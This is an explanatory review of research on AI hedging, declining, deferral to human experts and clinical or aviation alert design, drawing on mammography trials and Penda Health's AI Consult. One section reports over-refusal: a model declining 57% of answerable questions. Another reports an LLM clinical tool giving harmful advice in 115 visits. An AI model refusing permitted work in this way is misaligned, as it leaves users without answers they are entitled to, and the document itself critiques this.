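Leaving out a doubtful fact is riskier when that fact is a warning. An assistant may be sure that ibuprofen relieves back pain but unsure whether it causes bleeding when taken with warfarin. If it tells a patient on warfarin only about the pain relief, its answer is accurate but dangerous. A vaguer warning, such as "some painkillers need care with blood thinners", is safer but doesn't tell her whether to take the tablet. For advice like this, the assistant should keep the specific warning and say that it is unsure.

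### The cost of declining too often

Declining a question can also mean losing a right answer. If an assistant declines 100 questions on which it is 85% confident, it avoids 15 wrong answers but loses 85 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 5.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. Some models decline far too readily. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

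Users may also leave for a system that answers everything. Whether this hurts them depends on how accurate that system is. In the earlier example (70% confidence, c = 4), answering is worth −0.5 and declining is worth 0 if the user waits. If the user instead relies on a rival that is right 60% of the time, the outcome is worth −1, so declining is better on average only if fewer than half of users switch. If the rival is right 95% of the time, switching is worth 0.75, and the user gains even though the first company loses a customer.

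A user who leaves because an assistant declines to answer will probably look for one that answers more readily. Such a system can give more right answers but also many more wrong ones, as with Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience.

None of these studies measured how many users stop using an assistant that declines to answer. The ratings Nahar and colleagues collected suggest that an occasional non-answer doesn't put most people off, but those people rated 18 replies in one sitting, and at most four were non-answers. A user could well stop using an assistant that declined half of her questions every day.

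AVA declined between 40% and 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports. In July 2025 the World Bank expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and the share fell below 10% and stayed there. Adding evidence is a better way to reduce non-answers than lowering the threshold for answering, because it doesn't require the assistant to guess. But it works only for questions that a document can answer. For the rest, the assistant has to ask the user or pass the case to someone who can find out.

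## What happens when a system hands a case to an expert?

The earlier calculations for deferral assumed that experts decide deferred cases just as they would have without an AI. Designers usually make the same assumption when they test deferral systems. They collect the model's predictions and the decisions of people working alone on the same cases, then calculate what would happen if the people's decisions replaced the model's on the deferred cases.

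This shortcut lets a designer compare hundreds of deferral rules without running a new experiment for each. But a pharmacist who receives a deferred case knows that the system had trouble with it, and she sees a different mix of cases than before, so her accuracy may change. In the earlier medicines example (c = 4), passing a case to a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time was worth 0.45. Each percentage point of accuracy she loses lowers that value by 0.05. At 86% accuracy, the handover would be worth 0, the same as giving no answer to a patient who waits.

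### Telling people that the AI deferred

The wildlife-camera system described earlier defers about 1% of its images. Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online to judge 80 of these deferred images. They varied whether they told people that the AI had deferred and whether they showed them its prediction. Each person judged 20 images under each of the four combinations.

| Share of images judged correctly | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
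|---|---|---|
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | 56–57% |

(The figures in the right-hand column follow from averages that the researchers published.)

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Among people who saw only the prediction, correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. Correct predictions had a smaller effect because people already tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right.

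It is less clear why the deferral notice helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent. Participants may also have looked less carefully at images without a notice, assuming they were easy, because they didn't know that the AI had deferred all 80 images. In that case, the comparison would overstate how much the notice helped. A separate group that was never told about an AI would have been a better baseline.

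Deferring these images also achieved little. People were right only about half the time on the images that the AI got wrong. With the images in their natural proportions, the participants would have been right on roughly 60%, compared with 57.7% for the AI. The volunteers who labelled the photographs were right about 96% of the time overall. They had more practice, but a designer who used their average to predict accuracy on the deferred images would still have greatly overestimated it.

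### "The model defers to you"

An AI can also withhold part of its advice on a case and show the rest. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. The condition has three common causes, and a patient can have any combination of them. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with steroids, so every patient required three separate treatment decisions.

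The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, they saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each cause. Three of these six patients had at least one score that the researchers had marked as likely to mislead. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked scores, along with all the other scores.

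The researchers chose which scores to withhold by comparing them with the true diagnoses, which several physicians had established from the patients' records. They deliberately made the selection slightly imperfect, so about 10% of the withheld predictions were right. The results below cover only the decisions affected by those predictions.

| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
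| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the error rates don't combine exactly into the accuracy figures.)

Withholding the bad predictions stopped clinicians from giving the extra treatments those predictions encouraged, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Out of 100 patients who needed a particular treatment, clinicians missed it in 31 without AI and in 42 when the AI deferred. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may do more harm in this illness than giving an unnecessary one, since delaying the right antibiotic can be dangerous.

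The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not, and the margins of error were wide (47% to 75% without AI, 40% to 69% with deferral). The researchers tested each AI condition against the baseline without AI, so they did not test whether 55% is really better than 50%. Their main planned outcome was the accuracy of diagnoses, not treatment decisions, though they say it followed the same trends. The result is a good reason to check for missed treatments before using such a system, but 11 percentage points is a rough estimate of the effect.

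### Why clinicians might miss more

Clinicians may have taken the deferral as weak evidence against the diagnosis. Someone who sees a high score for heart failure and "the model defers to you" beside pneumonia could conclude that the AI had found no pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians to choose the correct meaning of the message before they could continue, but a clinician could pass that check and still forget the meaning four patients later.

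Another possibility is that the visible scores drew attention to the other diagnoses. People tend to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily, which psychologists call availability bias. If this is the reason, clinicians should miss more treatments when the AI displays a high score for another cause, whereas if they are reading deferral as "no", they should miss treatments even when the other scores are low.

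The order of the cases could also have affected the results, because clinicians always judged the patients without AI first. By the later cases, they may have been tired or in a hurry and selected fewer treatments. This would fit the rise in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both AI groups. But clinicians should then have selected fewer unneeded treatments too, and those didn't fall below the baseline when the AI deferred. A group that judged all nine patients without AI would show how much the order contributed.

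Clinicians rated the affected patients as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred than when it showed every score or when they had no AI. In the wildlife experiment, the researchers attributed better performance to a sense of difficulty. Among the clinicians, that sense came with more missed treatments, so warning an expert that a case is hard can't be enough.

Clinicians who had used decision support tools before seemed to cope better.

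| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, prior use (78 clinicians) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Correct decisions, no prior use (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, prior use | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Missed treatments, no prior use | 30% | 43% | 43% |

The comparison doesn't establish that experience teaches people what a deferral means, because it was exploratory and the groups differed in other ways. The experienced clinicians were older, and more of them were men and physicians. Being a physician is unlikely to explain their recovery, because physicians overall regained only 2 of the 10 points they had lost to misleading predictions. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, regained 13 of 18. The question about experience also referred to "a clinical decision support tool", which can mean an ordinary pop-up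 alert as well as an AI.

The clinicians made these decisions in a 20-minute online survey, where they couldn't examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague, or wait a few hours and reconsider. Any of these might catch a missed treatment. But a busy ward also has pressures that could make the problem worse. Each clinician reviewed at most six patients with the AI, so they had little time to get used to it.

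The study used the true diagnoses to decide when to defer, so it deferred more accurately than any real system could. A real system would sometimes show a misleading score and would withhold more of the good ones. The study therefore tests how clinicians respond to the message under favourable conditions. Wording that gives the clinician a task, such as "Not assessed. Check for pneumonia yourself", might get a better response, but the experiment used only one version of the message.

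### A pile of similar cases

Deferral also tends to send experts a disproportionate share of the kinds of case that were rare in a model's training data, because the model is usually least sure about those. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three deferral methods. Only 3.2% of the chest X-rays used to train a model showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer about 10% of all X-rays, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

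Collapsed lungs would still be a minority of the X-rays deferred to the radiologist, about 12% to 16% if they are as common in the test images as in training. That is a more balanced mix than in the full set of X-rays. The deferred cases become unbalanced when one type is common in use but scarce in training. For another task, the researchers removed most examples of one type of galaxy from the training data, and that type then made up about 90% of the images deferred by two of the three methods.

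Next, 226 people classified 150 telescope images as smooth or non-smooth galaxies. Everyone learned at the start that an AI had deferred these images. One group saw equal numbers of each type, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. Nobody received feedback.

People did worse on whichever type of galaxy was more common among the images they saw. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced group, 62% when most images were smooth, and 79% when most were non-smooth. The pattern reversed for non-smooth galaxies. Overall, people averaged 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two.

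The researchers found no significant overall effect of the mix in their statistical model, despite that 10-point difference. This is because the model gives equal weight to the two types of galaxy, so a loss on one and a gain on the other roughly cancel out. A real queue isn't balanced that way, and if nine in ten cases are the type an expert now judges less accurately, her overall accuracy falls.

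Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a roughly even split and adjusted their answers towards it, much as students in a multiple-choice exam doubt a fifth "B" in a row. In the lopsided groups, but not the balanced one, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were more likely to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the main result, since adjusting towards an even split would produce errors mostly on the common type.

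The opposite error is better known from practical work. Airport screeners and radiologists reading mammograms miss more targets when targets are rare. Which error an expert makes probably depends on what she expects and whether she learns the right answers. A pharmacist who knows that most deferred prescriptions turn out to be safe may start approving them without checking carefully, while a new one may see problems that aren't there because she expects more problems. The galaxy experiment didn't try telling experts the usual mix of cases, which would be an easy remedy for false alarms but might lead experts to miss more real problems.

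### Getting the cases that suit people

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a learning-to-defer system on distorted photographs of objects such as bears and boats. The system passed on an image when it estimated that a person was more likely than the model to recognise it. In an experiment with 196 people, one group was told that the system had passed on the images they were labelling, another labelled the same kind of images without being told, and a third labelled images drawn at random.

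| | Told of the delegation | Not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images labelled correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (out of 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in their own ability (out of 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The 17-point gain came from giving people images that people find easier, not from delegation making them better at the task. The more useful comparison is with the AI's own accuracy on the images it passed on, which would have been only 60%. Combining the AI's labels with the people's gave 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. Those figures imply that the system delegated only about one image in six.

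Knowing about the delegation did not significantly change people's accuracy or satisfaction, so the usual assumption held up well for this task. People saw the whole image, chose a single label, and received no partial advice that could mislead them. The wildlife system, by contrast, selected images that were hard for the AI, many of which were also hard for people.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in accuracy to people's greater confidence in their abilities. But they measured confidence after the task, so people may have become more confident because they noticed they were doing well. The gain in satisfaction also depends on people being able to solve the cases they are given. A radiologist whose AI takes all the easy scans and leaves her the ambiguous ones may well enjoy her work less, and ten minutes of labelling pictures can't show how tired she would be after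 a full day.

### Learning when to show a prediction

A system that lets people make every decision can still choose when to show them its advice. Withholding a prediction because the model is unsure misses the point if people would have ignored the prediction anyway, or would have done even worse without it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, base the choice on how advice changes people's errors. For a case x, let r₀(x) be the chance that a person gets it wrong without the advice and r₁(x) the chance that they get it wrong with it. The value of showing the advice is

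VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

The best rule is to show the advice when this value is positive. If the system can show advice in only a limited number of cases, it should choose those with the highest values.

Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case for the first time both with and without advice. The researchers therefore use decisions from different people and train a model to estimate each error rate. They estimate the rates separately for each possible true answer. Suppose an email has a 70% chance of being fraudulent. Without advice, people miss 40% of frauds like it and wrongly flag 10% of similar legitimate emails, so

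r₀ = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31

If advice cuts missed frauds to 20% but raises false alarms to 20%, the error rate r₁ is 0.20. Showing the advice then lowers the error rate by 0.11, or 11 errors per 100 such emails.

In recorded decisions about emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. A policy that showed advice only where it seemed likely to help, on at most 30% of emails, reached about 81% accuracy. A simpler policy showed advice on the most uncertain cases, which are hard but not necessarily the ones where advice helps. It never did better than showing no advice.

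The advantage was smaller when 545 people used the system. Each classified 20 emails or distorted photographs, with advice available on at most 6 or 14 of them. For photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the policy controlled which items came with advice and 77% when they chose for themselves. For emails, the figures were nearly the same, at 82% and 83%.

People also followed advice about emails less often when it appeared automatically (85% of the time) than when they had asked for it (96%). This comparison exaggerates the effect of asking, since people who request advice are often unsure and so more willing to follow it. The advice was mostly right, and the policy's accuracy on emails would have risen from 82% to 85% if the AI's label had replaced people's answers whenever it appeared.

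The method also relies on the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues questioned. It estimates r₀ from people who had no assistance, then applies the estimate to people who know that an AI is advising them on some cases and not others. It also assumes that each decision depends only on the information shown for that case, but the galaxy experiment suggests that earlier answers can affect later ones. A developer could avoid the first problem by collecting the "without advice" decisions from people already using the system.

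Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people and an AI did better together when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI. Letting people decide when to involve the AI may therefore not work as well.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest test of sorting cases in actual patient care, examined whether an AI could decide which screening mammograms need a second radiologist. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists and the great majority of women screened don't have cancer.

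In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier studies of the same software, the mammograms scored 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening.

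Radiologists could see the score for every mammogram. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then looked at the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists were told to call those women back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. The workload and detection rates in this table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

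| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments provide, because the radiologists were making real decisions and the researchers followed the women afterwards.

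The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which generally have a worse outlook. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable because AI would save work, so the 18% upper end narrowly met their standard.

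The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% can overstate the benefit. It reflects 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, though finding them earlier may still help. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating those women harms them. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, which is encouraging, but the trial can't yet show how many women will live longer as a result of the extra detection.

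The sorting also made cancer much rarer on one list than on the other. If the trial's cancers followed the earlier pattern, about 1 in 17 women on the two-reader list had cancer, compared with perhaps 1 in 1,100 to 1,400 on the single-reader list. People tend to miss targets that are so rare, but the results give no sign that this outweighed the benefits of the whole procedure. Allowing only radiologists with more than two years of experience to read from the single-reader list may have helped. Clinics with less experienced readers might not do as well, and all the reading was done at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one version of the software.

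### Germany's experience

Germany's programme also normally has two radiologists read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the main paper from PRAIM, a study of AI in routine screening. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM covered 463,094 women. For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists using AI called back 37.4 and found 6.7 cancers, while those not using it called back 38.3 and found 5.7. About 18% of the women called back by radiologists using AI had cancer, compared with 15% of those called back without it.

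Detection rose in both studies, by about 18% in PRAIM and 29% in MASAI, and PRAIM covered a much larger population. German radiologists also called women back at nearly twice the Swedish rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on Sweden's low recall rate. But PRAIM wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the radiologists may account for some of the increase. Detection figures also don't show how many cancers appeared between screenings, when missed cancers would come to light.

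Other trials used AI in different roles, so their results are hard to combine with these. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, groups MASAI with the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, which tested an AI in place of one of two radiologists, and a Korean study in which an AI assisted a single reader. The review calculates an average effect for all three but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions.

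### Assigning readers and withholding predictions

MASAI's success is not evidence that "the model defers to you" works. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and always saw the AI's score, which determined how much human attention the case received. In the respiratory study, every case received the same attention from one clinician, and the system removed some information the clinician would otherwise have had.

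The two approaches also select cases for different reasons. Selective prediction withholds advice that is probably wrong, so it needs a good estimate of the AI's errors. MASAI assigned a second reader to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, even if the AI's prediction was quite certain. Two radiologists would read a mammogram with an obvious tumour, even if the first had no doubt. This makes sense if the priority is to avoid missing cancers, but it doesn't direct help to the cases where the AI's predictions are least certain.

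MASAI's software and a selective system also fail in different ways. If MASAI's software gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist reads the woman's images instead of two. That radiologist may still find the cancer, but has seen the low score and may look less carefully because of it. If a selective system makes a wrong prediction and does not withhold it, the clinician sees it with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

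A hospital can reduce the AI's influence on its experts by having them decide before they see its output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how ScreenTrustCAD did this in the part of the trial that used the AI as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so no reader had to work out what a blank meant. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had marked it. But this arrangement keeps both radiologists on every case, so it loses the reduction in workload that made triage attractive.

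## When do people stop responding to warnings?

Hedges, deferrals and alarms work only if people still pay attention to them. Doctors and air traffic controllers see many warnings a day, most of them unnecessary. This could plausibly lead to alert fatigue, where people respond less to warnings as they see more of them. But the figures usually quoted as evidence of alert fatigue often measure something else.

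### Why most alarms for a rare danger are false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 prescriptions contains a dangerous combination of drugs, and that an alarm goes off for 95% of the dangerous prescriptions and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, the alarm goes off on average for 9.5 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 500 of the 9,990 safe ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

More generally, let b be the share of cases that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and f the share of safe cases that do. The share of alarms that are true is

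bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f)

When dangerous prescriptions are very rare, the share of alarms that are true depends far more on how often the system flags safe prescriptions than on how many dangerous ones it catches. If 1 in 1,000 prescriptions is dangerous and the system flags 5% of the safe ones, about 98% of its alarms will be false even if it catches every dangerous one. For half of its alarms to be true, it would have to flag only about 0.1% of safe prescriptions.

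Laboratory experiments tend to hide this problem because danger is common in them. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit simulation, about half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so roughly 70% of the alerts were true even in the version with more false alarms. If only 1 aircraft in 100 had been on a conflicting course, about 2% of the alerts in that version would have been true.

Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms, but the alarm then misses more real dangers. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains this trade-off with signal detection theory. Reducing both kinds of error requires evidence that separates danger from safety more clearly.

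An alarm system can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. If each of the 509 alarms takes ten seconds to check, clinicians can find nine or ten dangerous prescriptions in 85 minutes, but only if they keep checking. Suppose a stricter system flags only 7 of the 10 dangerous prescriptions, along with 50 safe ones. If clinicians act on 90% of its true alarms, they stop 6.3 dangerous prescriptions. To stop as many with the original system, they would have to act on at least 66% of its true alarms, while seeing about nine times as many alarms overall.

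### How often clinicians override prescribing alerts

Hospital software checks prescriptions as clinicians enter them and shows an alert if it finds a problem such as an allergy or a drug interaction. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such systems. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts. In most of the studies, reviewers judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by comparing patients' records with published guidelines.

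| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interactions between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(Each range runs from the lowest study to the highest. The review's summary gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts, but one of the studies it lists found 12%.)

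An alert about ibuprofen and warfarin would belong in the second row, where the judgements vary most. In one of the studies, set in intensive care, clinicians overrode about 87% of interaction alerts, and reviewers found none of the overrides appropriate. In another, also in intensive care, clinicians overrode about 92%, and reviewers found 82% of the overrides appropriate. Hospitals with similar override rates can therefore have very different problems.

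Clinicians at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Only about 10% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The hospital could probably drop many of these alerts, although an earlier dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug.

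Clinicians at this hospital overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. This is more worrying than the overall rate because it suggests that severity made little difference to their decisions. Physicians also told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option. But if nearly all the alerts about severe reactions were false too, careful physicians would have overridden nearly all of them.

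### Why an override rate doesn't measure fatigue

A high override rate doesn't always mean that people have alert fatigue. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, checked 382 alerts from a Korean emergency department against the patients' records. Physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, but a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse who reviewed the cases judged 92.4% of the responses appropriate, because few of the alerts were relevant to the patient.

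| | Relevant alerts (28) | Irrelevant alerts (354) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 13 | 340 |
| Inappropriate response | 15 | 8 |
| Reviewers couldn't decide | 0 | 6 |

The override rate combines 340 sensible overrides with 15 mistaken ones. The physicians heeded 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones, so they weren't dismissing alerts blindly. Fatigue may explain some of the relevant alerts they overrode, but so may unclear wording or honest disagreement. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on which responses were appropriate. The researchers had also picked 20 kinds of alert that physicians often overrode, so the results don't describe the whole system.

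Even the override rate depends on how researchers count. The hospital's software recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but the patients' records showed that physicians had often cancelled an order and then entered it again within 48 hours. After the researchers reclassified those cases as overrides, only 27 heeded alerts remained.

A study shows fatigue only if people respond less to equally useful alerts after seeing more of them. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians accepted fewer alerts as the number grew, especially repeated ones. This is closer to a measure of fatigue, but repeated alerts are also less useful. A doctor who has already checked that a patient tolerates morphine learns nothing from a second alert about it. However, doctors who get used to dismissing repeated alerts may start dismissing new ones too.

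Such a habit had many chances to form at the Alabama hospital, which averaged 11 allergy alerts per patient. Software can reduce repeated alerts without hiding new dangers. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest a snooze function that silences an alert until the situation changes.

### Do levels of severity help?

Designers often divide alerts into levels so that the serious ones stand out. Wickens and Colcombe compared an on-off alert with one that added a "maybe" level for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. The extra level had no general benefit. In the first of their two experiments, it made the pilots' errors on the flying task about 7% larger. It also sped up their responses to conflicts when the flying task was easy, but slowed them when the task was hard.

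One possible reason is that the "maybe" level covered only the most borderline cases, so pilots still had to study the display themselves. Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend alerts that become more conspicuous as a situation becomes more urgent, and some earlier experiments on graded alarms found a benefit. A level is most likely to help if it calls for a different action. A controller can leave a mild alert for a few seconds and deal with a serious one at once, but a busy pilot can't tell from "maybe" how to respond.

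### Air traffic controllers who had already acted

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records of 497 alerts from five facilities to test whether false alerts make people stop responding, known as the "cry-wolf" effect. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts didn't miss more true alerts or respond to them later, and their aircraft didn't come too close together more often.

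The researchers found that controllers often responded before the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues had found the same when they matched 607 conflict alerts to voice recordings. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. A controller who is already watching two aircraft converge doesn't need to trust the alert in order to act.

Controllers said nothing to the pilots in response to 62% of the conflict alerts on aircraft flying between airports, and 44% of those near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figures were 91% and 61%. Many of these flights had special arrangements, such as military exercises, that the controllers knew about but that weren't in the software. Other alerts ended within seconds, before any response could have had an effect.

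Two publications use these data to estimate how many alerts were a nuisance. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% and 44% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, based on how many got no response. The 2007 report puts the figure at 81% to 87%, apparently because it also counts alerts that came after the controller had already acted. Near airports, for example, 44% got no response and 67% of the rest came too late to be useful, for a total of about 81%. These late alerts can be true, which helps explain why far more alerts were a nuisance than were false.

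Both estimates treat a lack of response as a sign that the alert was unnecessary, so they can't show that controllers were right to ignore it. Better evidence is that none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the larger sample led to a recorded error, though a sample of that size could easily miss a failure that happens once in a thousand alerts. The FAA requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Investigators of one accident found that someone had muted an altitude alarm's speaker with paper and masking tape.

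Controllers also had advantages that the hospital clinicians lacked. About half of their conflict alerts were true, while only 7% of the Korean alerts were relevant. They could check an alert by glancing at the radar, and they knew that ignoring a true one could end in a collision. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a moderate cry-wolf effect, especially since they may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were.

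The result may not hold where almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a system in West African airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts classified 313 of them as false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been wrong only twice. The system produced false alerts partly because it combined aircraft positions from different sensors incorrectly.

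The cockpit simulation showed a small cry-wolf effect. Pilots who got more false alarms took about a second longer to respond when the flying task was easy or when the alert had three levels, but across all conditions their average response time didn't differ significantly from that of the other pilots. They were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless aircraft, perhaps because waiting gave them a clearer view of where each aircraft was heading. Slower compliance can therefore be an improvement if people use the time to check. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect could grow in systems where most alerts are false.

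### Tuning AI Consult in Nairobi

The most detailed account of alert design for a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and treat conditions ranging from infections to high blood pressure. In 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to review their notes when they clicked a button. The officers used it in only about 60% of visits.

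*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from that year. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them, although nearly all the advice followed local guidelines. But the model made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. Persuading clinicians to follow the tool more often would not have been enough, because they already accepted more than half of the harmful advice.

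Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the new version ran in the background and checked the notes whenever a clinician finished a section. It had three levels:

- green, a tick that meant no concerns
- yellow, a bell that the clinician could open or ignore
- red, a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing

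Penda set the thresholds mainly by changing the examples of each colour in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always triggered a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too, but this produced so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. These alerts were medically reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to avoid them.

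Other problems were unrelated to the thresholds. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of an unfinished note, which produced another red alert. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited after each step in case a warning was coming. Some advice called for tests the clinics didn't offer. An override rate would have counted all of these problems as clinicians ignoring the AI.

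### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the new tool with clinicians who didn't. For the second group, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. This gave the researchers a baseline that most studies of overrides lack. They counted a visit as "left in red" if any part of the notes was still red at its last check.

At first, the alerts had almost no effect. Clinicians who could see them left 35% to 40% of visits in red, about the same as those who couldn't. Penda then fixed delays in the software, had respected colleagues at each clinic promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests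 that clinicians had learned to avoid some of the mistakes.

Over these 11 weeks, clinicians' average response to alerts improved with exposure, the opposite of fatigue. Penda's coaching probably explains much of the improvement. But the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse towards the end, and some clinicians complained of alert fatigue in a survey.

Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. Some of that improvement may be in the notes more than in the care. Clinicians had an incentive to turn red alerts yellow or green, which they could sometimes do by writing more, and their notes got longer. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

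The colours did carry information about diagnosis and treatment.

| Colour of the last check | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

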